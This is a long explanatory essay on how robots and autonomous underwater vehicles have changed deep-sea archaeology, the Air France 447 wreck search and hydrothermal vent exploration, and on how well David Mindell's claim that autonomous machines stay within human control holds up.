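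They first tried it off Ashkelon, Israel, on one of two Phoenician cargo ships from the eighth century BC. Data from five passes indicated objects buried under the pile of amphoras. They planned to survey in closely spaced lines, build a three-dimensional map of what lay below and view it in horizontal slices. Foley and Mindell call this "virtual excavation", and archaeologists on land do something similar with ground-penetrating radar. They did not expect it to answer every question about a site, since a sonar slice might show an object but not what a jar once contained. They thought it could also help archaeologists decide where to dig.

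Robots have since begun to excavate wrecks. *Robotic Tools for Deep Water Archaeology* (Bingham, Foley and colleagues, 2010), which Mindell co-wrote, reports that in 2003 a team fitted the ROV Hercules with digging equipment for an ancient wreck in the Black Sea. A Norwegian team used similar means to excavate a wreck in the North Sea before a gas company laid a pipeline there.

### The dispute over robotic archaeology

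Bingham and colleagues recall that scientists on the 1989 expedition to Skerki Bank worried about doing archaeology entirely through a robot, without "being there". Ten years later, sixty archaeologists, engineers, oceanographers and lawyers met at MIT and argued more broadly about the new field, as Allen (1999) reported in *Technology and Archeology in the Deep Sea*.

The main critic was George Bass, whose 1960 excavation at Cape Gelidonya in Turkey had set a standard for underwater archaeology by giving more time to careful recording. Bass told the conference that finding a wreck and taking objects from it is not archaeology. He insisted that archaeologists, not engineers, must direct the work. He also believed he would have found none of his own ancient wrecks if he had relied only on new technology.

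Mindell conceded much of this, warning his fellow engineers that "measuring an artifact is not all that is needed to understand it". McCann replied that archaeology needs engineering and that collaboration was the only way forward. Foley and Mindell later wrote that flying an ROV over a wreck becomes archaeology only when precise measurement serves a proper research design, experts interpret the results, and the work bears on larger historical questions.

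The remaining disagreement was about authority, which is Mindell's question of which people do the work. Ballard, an oceanographer, was chief scientist in 1997, although archaeologists helped to lead the project. Foley soon persuaded Mindell that deep-water archaeology needed a research programme of its own, and in 1998 Mindell founded a group at MIT, DeepArch, to develop its methods, technology and scientific skills. Using the robot had created a demand for people who understood both amphoras and navigation. That counts against the idea that robots replace people one for one, but it does not answer Bass's concern about who should be in charge.

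A more recent exchange concerns how much a robot could do without people. Carvalho (2023), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, recommends a paper by Eleni Diamanti and colleagues on planning robotic surveys, and cites W. H. Krieger's 2012 paper *Theory, Locality, and Methodology in Archaeology: Just Add Water?* on what underwater archaeology takes from work on land. Diamanti's team argues that archaeologists on land interpret as they work, while fieldwork under water is mostly set tasks, with interpretation done later. They want vehicles that can carry out a survey without people constantly making decisions. One reviewer, Marco Moderato, partly disagreed, saying that underwater excavations in layers follow the same general method as those on land. If he is right, a robot that digs will need an archaeologist's judgement during the dive, because each layer affects what to do next.

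The other dispute was about ownership. The Italian government publicly called the 1997 researchers "pirates", according to UNH Magazine. Foley maintains that they were in international waters and acted legally and ethically, but he came to believe that "perception is all that matters". Ballard and McCann had begun the project partly to draw attention to the plundering of deep wrecks.

Foley and Mindell argue that depth protects these sites, since sport divers cannot reach them and ships equipped to reach them are easy to spot. That protection weakens as the equipment spreads. By 1999, according to Ballard, more than a hundred ROVs could dive below 2,000 metres, and most belonged to commercial operators. Foley and Mindell therefore gave the wrecks' coordinates to local authorities but did not publish them.

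### Chios, the Black Sea and Camarat 4

Later surveys applied the method faster and with other vehicles. In 2005 a Greek and American team that included Foley and Mindell used an AUV called SeaBED to survey a wreck from the fourth century BC off the Greek island of Chios. The wreck lay 70 metres down, too deep for ordinary scuba diving. SeaBED was two metres long and weighed about 200 kilograms, so a small boat could launch it, whereas an ROV in deep water needs a ship that can hold its position, which may cost tens of thousands of dollars a day. In four dives within 24 hours, SeaBED took more than 7,000 pictures and mapped the site with sonar. The images showed over 350 amphoras.

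The survey could not show what the jars had carried. The team learned this from two amphoras that Greek scientists had raised the year before. DNA from the wall of one came from olive and oregano, although archaeologists usually assume that jars of this type held wine.

A much larger project recorded 65 wrecks in the Black Sea between 2015 and 2017, at depths from 40 to 2,200 metres. Pacheco-Ruiz, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Sea Archaeological Survey in the Black Sea*, place it in a line of development from Skerki Bank through Chios. Their team used two ROVs. One flew fast, straight passes and could record a small wreck in fifteen minutes if nothing stood on it. A pilot steered the other around larger wrecks, first near the seafloor and then higher up, so its cameras caught every side. Software turned the overlapping pictures into three-dimensional models.

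The team also excavated small areas of four wrecks. The deepest wreck lay at 2,122 metres, and Pacheco-Ruiz and colleagues believe its excavation is the deepest ever carried out underwater. An operator uncovered the ship's steering gear using a suction dredge and a mechanical arm that transmitted a sense of touch. The team made models before and after digging to measure how much they had disturbed. Wood samples dated the ship's construction to about 410–370 BC.

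The French navy found Camarat 4, France's deepest known wreck, by accident. History Library's *L'épave la plus profonde référencée dans les eaux sous juridiction française* reproduces a statement from DRASSM, the culture ministry's underwater archaeology department, that dates the discovery to 4 March 2025. A naval unit was examining the seafloor off Ramatuelle, near Saint-Tropez, when it came across the wreck, which is 30 metres long and 7 wide and lies more than 2,500 metres down. In Archaeology Magazine's *Marine Archaeologists Locate Deepest Shipwreck Recorded in French Waters* (2025), DRASSM's director says the navy detected the wreck with sonar, returned with a camera and then sent a robot to take better pictures.

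In April 2026 the navy and DRASSM returned to the wreck for three days with an ROV on a cable from a tugboat. The Standard's *Diving robot explores mystery of France’s deepest shipwreck* describes two containers on deck that the archaeologists used as offices, much like Jason's control van. Archaeologists think the ship, a sixteenth-century merchant vessel, was carrying ceramics and metal bars from northern Italy. The navy keeps the wreck's location secret.

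### Did robots replace the divers?

The wrecks at Skerki Bank lay at around 800 metres and scuba reaches only about 50, so the robots there did not replace divers. Camarat 4 and the deeper Black Sea ships were also too deep for scuba. Before these surveys, many scholars had opposed searching deep water at all because they believed ancient sailors kept close to the coast and most wrecks would be there. Foley and Mindell argue that five wrecks at Skerki Bank, spanning some six centuries, show a trade route across the open sea. The robots let archaeologists do work there that they could not have done before, as Mindell's account of replacement predicts.

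The case for replacement is stronger for the submarine. In 1997 people went to the bottom in NR-1 to search, whereas the Black Sea team searched with vehicles on cables, and nobody went down to find Camarat 4. People still had to read the sonar and decide what to look at more closely, but they did it from a ship.

Shallower wrecks better show what happens to divers, because both people and robots can reach them. The Chios team hoped that AUVs would take over the slow mapping so that divers could excavate and interpret. At a second wreck off the island, about 40 metres down, divers brought up an amphora and the AUV took the photographs. Divers have kept some of the mapping too. In Sweden they took tens of thousands of photographs of the warship Mars, 75 metres down, for a model that the Black Sea team later tried to match at far greater depths. None of these projects measured whether archaeologists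 now employ fewer divers, so some divers may have lost jobs.

The wreck of La Lune, a ship of Louis XIV's navy, lies 90 metres down off Toulon. Ifremer (2025), the French ocean research institute, reported that robots in trials there had cleared away a fishing net, uncovered a water jar, cleaned a cannon and recorded the whole wreck in three dimensions. Ter Minassian (2026) reports in *Excavations of the ‘Lune’ wreck, Louis XIV’s great ship, tell the story* that navy divers dived to the wreck in the summer of 2026. A photograph with the article shows a diver helping to raise a 1.7-ton bronze cannon.

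## Autonomous vehicles: ABE, the Air France 447 search and the hunt for vents

Every vehicle at Skerki Bank in 1997 had either people inside it or a cable to the ship. The Autonomous Benthic ("seafloor") Explorer, or ABE, which Woods Hole engineers built in the early 1990s, had neither. On dives of up to a day, it followed a programmed course, avoided the terrain and returned to the surface with nobody steering. This makes it a good test of whether undersea robots can operate entirely on their own.

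### ABE as Alvin's scout

According to WHOI, the engineer Al Bradley developed the robot ABE to go on collecting data at known vent sites, because the submersible Alvin was expensive to use and its pilots wanted to keep it for finding new ones. Few scientists expected much from ABE, and funders turned the team down several times. On its first deep dive, in 1994, ABE sank to 4,100 metres and could not release its descent weights. Alvin had to retrieve it, according to Oceanus (2010).

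A mapping cruise in 1999 changed ABE's reputation. After that, it often worked in tandem with Alvin, diving at night and surfacing before dawn. Researchers used its data to draw new maps of the seafloor for the pilots and scientists about to go down. "We were like hikers with no heading," said Dana Yoerger, who programmed ABE. Chris German, a geochemist who used ABE often, thought it sampled better than a person could because it never got bored.

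ABE's successor, Sentry, does the same job. On an expedition described in ECO Magazine's *Five New Hydrothermal Vents Discovered in the Eastern Tropical Pacific Ocean*, Sentry mapped at night and the team used the maps each morning to plan Alvin's dive. About 60 per cent of Sentry's cruises also include an ROV or a crewed submersible, according to UNOLS (2026). Other institutions work this way too. Widdows (2026), in *AUV Mission Supports Discovery of Atlantic Hydrothermal Vent Fields*, reports that scientists used a new AUV's maps of nearly 147 square kilometres of the mid-Atlantic seafloor to choose where to send an ROV, and found two previously unknown vent fields.

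### The search for Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic between Brazil and Africa on 1 June 2009, killing everyone aboard. Mindell opens *Our Robots, Ourselves* with the crash and the robots that found the wreckage "more than two years later", but they found it after 22 months. *Sea Search Operations* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, dates the first sonar sign of the wreck to 2 April 2011 and its identification to the following day.

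Their report also covers an earlier failed search that Mindell mentions only in passing. In April and May 2010, three REMUS 6000 vehicles, the type that later found the wreck, searched for it. Together with a towed sonar, they covered almost 6,300 square kilometres and found nothing, because people had sent them to the wrong places.

Before the 2011 search, the engineers improved the vehicles slightly to follow steeper slopes, but the larger change was in where to look. The investigators asked Metron, an analysis company, to use all the earlier failed searches to map where the wreck was most likely to be. In 2009 the US Navy had towed listening devices through the area near the aircraft's last known position and heard no signal from its locator beacons. If the beacons had stopped working, that silence was little evidence against the area, which became a likely place again. The wreck was there,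 about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position.

Each vehicle flew about 60 metres above the bottom along parallel lanes roughly 700 metres apart, for up to 20 hours. Its sonar reached up to 700 metres to either side, so most of the seafloor appeared in two passes. Two vehicles searched while the third spent about three hours on the ship, where a team of twelve Woods Hole engineers, working twelve-hour shifts, charged its batteries and loaded its next route. Downloading the data took 45 minutes, and processing it for a quick look took another 30.

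Engineers then read the sonar data, a task that Mindell writes takes "subtle judgment not easily left solely to a computer". They scrolled through days of sonar data showing rock and smooth bottom before the eighteenth mission's data showed a cluster of echoes about 600 metres long and 200 wide. They sent a vehicle back to photograph it from about ten metres up, and the pictures showed an engine, a wing and landing gear.

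A cable ship then brought an ROV to recover the flight recorders. Its pilots first searched places that investigators had picked from the photographs, and when that failed, they flew a grid with lines five metres apart. They raised the flight data recorder's memory unit on 1 May and the cockpit voice recorder on 3 May. The investigators noted that colour photographs would have helped, since the recorders are orange and the AUVs' photographs were black and white.

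Mindell's four questions get a different answer at each stage:

| When | Who | Where | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Investigators and Metron's analysts | On land | Decided where to search |
| Before each dive | Engineers | On the ship | Programmed the lanes |
| During a dive | Vehicle operators | On the ship | Followed the vehicle by sound and could redirect it |
| After each dive | Engineers and sonar experts | On the ship | Read the sonar and ordered photographs |
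| After the discovery | ROV pilots and investigators | On a second ship | Found and raised the recorders |

The vehicles made few decisions in any of this. The case therefore supports Mindell's description of 2011 well, but it does not settle whether the work required humans or whether the software of the time could not yet do it.

Software has since taken over part of the sonar reading. In November 2026 the survey company Bedrock announced that its AUVs now run a program that picks out possible objects on the seafloor, according to Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026). The program takes less than a minute at the end of each survey line, and people no longer have to look at every mile of seafloor to produce a first list. When the vehicle surfaces, it sends the candidates ashore with their sonar images,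 and experts still accept or reject them while the vehicle is at the site. Bedrock's head of data, Bridgit Boulahanis, said that "a list of coordinates from an algorithm isn't a true contact".

### Kinsey's plan for tracing vents

Searching for a hydrothermal vent is harder to program than searching for an aircraft. Hot fluid from the vent rises and spreads into a plume far larger than the vent itself, and tides move the plume around. WHOI's *Young Pup Teaches an Old Robot New Tricks* compares the task to finding a campfire on a moonless night from a helicopter two miles above the smoke.

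ABE's team usually searched for vents in three dives. On the first, ABE flew back and forth about 250 metres above the seafloor, measuring temperature and chemistry. On the second, it mapped the most promising areas from 50 metres, and on the third, it took photographs from a few metres up. Between dives, scientists studied the data and decided where to send it next.

In 2004 a doctoral student, Mike Jakuba, turned German's hunches about where vents might be into a program that let ABE score its own readings and return to the best places during a dive, a choice a person would otherwise have made afterward. ABE returned by itself to the area German considered most important, and did in one dive what normally took two. German joked that if a machine could learn his skill within weeks, perhaps "what you're famous for isn't all that special after all". This was a single trial, however, and the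 program copied the judgment of a scientist who was on hand to check it.

James Kinsey, who joined the same laboratory about twenty years after Mindell, wanted to go further. He began building models of how plumes spread, so that a vehicle could follow faint traces down to the vent. In a passage that Mindell read aloud at Google, Kinsey comes to think that giving the vehicle so much autonomy was probably a mistake from the beginning. He had several separate reasons:

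- The vehicle would need "a lot of context that may not be available to it".
- Exploration has poorly defined tasks in a changing environment, so anything written into the program is an assumption that may not hold on the next dive.
- People on the ship could not tell what the vehicle was doing. If it wandered off to the south-west, they would not know whether it had found something or broken down.
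- The vehicles are expensive, and "people like to know where their stuff is".

### Which of Kinsey's reasons still hold

Engineers have made progress on the problem of context. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Autonomous Localization of Seafloor Fluid Flow Sources* describes a September 2024 test of a plume-tracing program on two Sentry dives at Vailulu'u, an underwater volcano in American Samoa. The program ran on land, using readings that Sentry sent back during the dive. It selected smaller areas for a closer survey, and its selections matched well with what experienced plume hunters would have picked. Navigators on the ship then redirected the vehicle. An ROV had just visited a vent there, so the team was testing the method at a vent it already knew about.

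Higgins, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Exploration of Deep-Sea Hydrothermal Plumes*, tested a more ambitious program in simulation. The simplest method sends the vehicle to the strongest reading so far and searches again from there, which can miss the true peak. Their program instead estimates the plume's strength everywhere nearby, along with how uncertain each estimate is, and scores each place roughly like this:

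score = predicted strength + *k* × uncertainty

A larger *k* sends the vehicle to places it has less information about, and a smaller one keeps it near the strongest readings. Nearly 60 per cent of the runs ended within 200 metres of the vent. The 50 runs that began three kilometres away finished an average of 558 metres from it. Many of the failed runs began near a misleading offshoot of the plume. The team plans to try the program on Sentry next.

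Sentry's own engineers met the problem at sea while testing a program to detect cloudy water, which can be a sign of methane seeping from the seafloor. Sean Kelley, who leads the Sentry programme, recalls in Oceanus' *Exploring Atlantic seeps* (2026) that the vehicle drove into the bottom and stirred up its own cloud. The program measured cloudiness correctly but had no rule about where the cloud should come from. Better software can prevent this mistake and many others, once somebody has thought of them or the vehicle has enough examples to learn from.

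Software can make a vehicle much easier to redirect when goals change, but a person still has to decide what to look for. *Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling* (2026) presents a method for reef surveys that needs only one labelled picture of the target, such as a particular coral, and works without constant supervision. A scientist who becomes interested in another species can supply another picture.

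On a 2023 expedition, German's team wanted water from different parts of a vent plume to learn what happens to the iron in it. The National Deep Submergence Facility's *How to catch a plume* describes scientists and Sentry's engineers sitting together, watching the readings on a map and changing the vehicle's course during the dive. Victoria Preston, who wrote the mapping program, updated it every day as she saw how they used it. The scientists were partly working out what they wanted as they went. A vehicle could suggest the next sample, but better navigation would not help it decide which question about iron mattered most.

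A vehicle that follows its readings can also produce a biased map. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of robots in research, describes two autonomous vehicles that mapped patches of microscopic algae in three dimensions, changed course as they went and used the maps to decide where to take samples. The vehicles went where the readings were interesting, so their maps do not represent the whole area evenly. Following a plain grid is slower but less biased, and the choice between the two methods depends on what the data are for.

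Designers can make a vehicle's decisions much easier to understand. Mindell gives the example of a full-size cargo helicopter he helped to develop, which had to land near a marine who had only fifteen minutes' training. The team hid the helicopter's complicated algorithms inside a few simple states, and the marine could tell it to go away, circle or choose another landing place. A submersible could similarly report that it had turned south-west to follow a chemical trace. Such a report would answer Kinsey's question and be brief enough for Sentry, which can send only short text messages by sound.

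Reliable software would make losing the vehicle less likely, but it cannot make the vehicle cheap. Not everyone has been as cautious as Kinsey's remark suggests. ABE disappeared off Chile in March 2010, on its 222nd research dive, probably because a glass float imploded. Yoerger wrote afterwards that his team had always accepted the risk of working in remote places with no chance of rescue, because insisting on a backup vehicle would have made some expeditions unaffordable.

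### The perfect five and the moment of handover

Mindell's "perfect five", the halfway point between manual and fully automatic control, came out of his work on Apollo. He found that Neil Armstrong had moved the computer to a less automated setting to land on the moon, rather than switching it off and landing by hand, as legend has it. The computer held the craft's orientation while Armstrong adjusted its descent with a switch. This gave Mindell the idea that a very advanced computer can be one that gives a person better control.

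Mindell pictures autonomy as an oddly shaped cloud in three-dimensional space, with vehicles passing in and out of it. Underwater, the edge of the cloud depends largely on communication. A vehicle can receive guidance only while sound signals reach it, and otherwise has to rely on its program. The 2024 trial moved that edge, because for the first time people on land received data from an AUV in the deep ocean and sent guidance back while it was still working. Sentry became easier to direct from a distance while its engineers were trying to make it more independent.

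Flight 447 shows the danger of a poor handover from automation to people. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automatic system shut itself off and left two surprised pilots in control. They lost control of the aircraft after about a minute. Mindell says the computers could have kept it stable for some time without airspeed data if the programmers had allowed it, and he wants engineers to design better handovers. He also says the pilots' manual skills had clearly declined. This is a problem for the perfect five, since people who rarely fly by hand may be least able to do so when they have to take over. The engineers who found the wreckage had an easier task because their vehicles returned to the deck, and they had more than an hour to prepare the data before anyone had to make a decision.

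### A version of the argument that could fail

"At that point, it's on Sentry," the engineer Christopher Thierauf said of the moment after launch. Zaccaria (2024), who reported the remark from an expedition, added that it is also on the people who assembled and programmed the vehicle. That is true, but it is true of every machine, so no robot could be a counterexample to a "wrapper of human control" defined this broadly.

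Mindell's historical claim that people add controls as machines approach real use suggests a testable prediction. As an autonomous vehicle moves from trials to routine work with expensive equipment at stake, its operators should keep or add points at which a person approves or can change its next action. If they steadily remove those points and are satisfied with the results, the claim is wrong.

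The undersea record gives Mindell's account mixed support. The 2023 iron expedition fits it, because scientists took part in the middle of dives that an AUV would normally have made alone. So does Bedrock's system, which brings in an expert within minutes, where analysts used to see the data days or months later. Sentry fits less easily, because long experience in the field has made its operators want to loosen control. It followed instructions exactly for years and had made 801 dives by mid-2026, but Kelley's team now plans to rewrite its control system so that it can leave its route, inspect a seep and resume the survey. If the team restores an approval step after a season or two, that will support Mindell's account. Otherwise, the case will support his critics.

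Other projects are automating human tasks that Mindell once treated as typical. He wrote that the vehicles in the Air France search "constantly returned to their human makers for information, energy, and guidance". *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (2026) reports trials of a vehicle that finds a station on the seabed, docks, recharges and goes back out to inspect structures. The vehicle worked autonomously at a depth of 90 metres. In September 2026 a robot built by the mining company Impossible Metals descended more than 4,000 metres, picked up about 450 grams of metal-rich nodules and returned, according to Marine Technology News' *Impossible Metals Tests AI Autonomous Deep Sea Mining Robot* (2026). People chose the target and will decide whether the company may mine.

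In the spring before Mindell's book came out, his MIT colleague Brian Williams tried a system that let an undersea glider plan and replan its own mission from goals that engineers supplied. Williams says in *Engineers hand "cognitive" control to underwater robots* (Chu, 2015) that he wanted to show that vehicles could do this "alone, without human support", and the article suggests that such systems could shrink the team needed at sea. UNOLS's *Sentry Update* (2026) lists eleven people who support Sentry, four of them software engineers. That is a lot of people for one vehicle, but a single figure cannot show whether the number is rising or falling.

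### From the deep sea to ordinary life

Mindell thinks extreme environments show what is coming elsewhere, but ocean science is unusual in ways that favour his argument. An expedition goes somewhere new to find out something nobody knows. It takes an expensive vehicle and a ship full of specialists whose time is already paid for, so keeping them involved adds little cost. A warehouse or delivery company repeats a well-defined task many thousands of times, which gives its engineers more examples to learn from and its managers a stronger reason to remove each human decision. Seabed mining and inspection are more like this repetitive work than vent hunting is, and engineers in those fields are aiming for less supervision.

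Everyday settings are also harder for robots than the seafloor because robots have to share them with people. ABE had only rock to avoid. Mindell points out that engineers learned decades ago to fly an uncrewed aircraft from one place to another, but that flying one through airspace and airports full of other people is much harder. A robot in such places has to be predictable to people who never agreed to work with it. This supports his case for designing machines around people, though those people may be bystanders rather than operators.

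Cars have tested his extension of the argument most directly. In 2015 Mindell wanted automation to relieve drivers of boredom and reduce accidents while keeping them deeply involved, and he had "a lot of trouble imagining" someone asleep in the back on a highway. He thought a person on the spot would always have something to add. By 2026, taxis with nobody at the wheel carry paying passengers in several American cities. They still have a wrapper in his broad sense, since Waymo's cars, for example, have a pull-over button and remote staff who can advise the car in a confusing situation. But his more specific expectation, that a safe car would need an involved driver, has not held for these services. They also avoid the kind of handover that proved fatal on flight 447, because passengers are never asked to take the controls.
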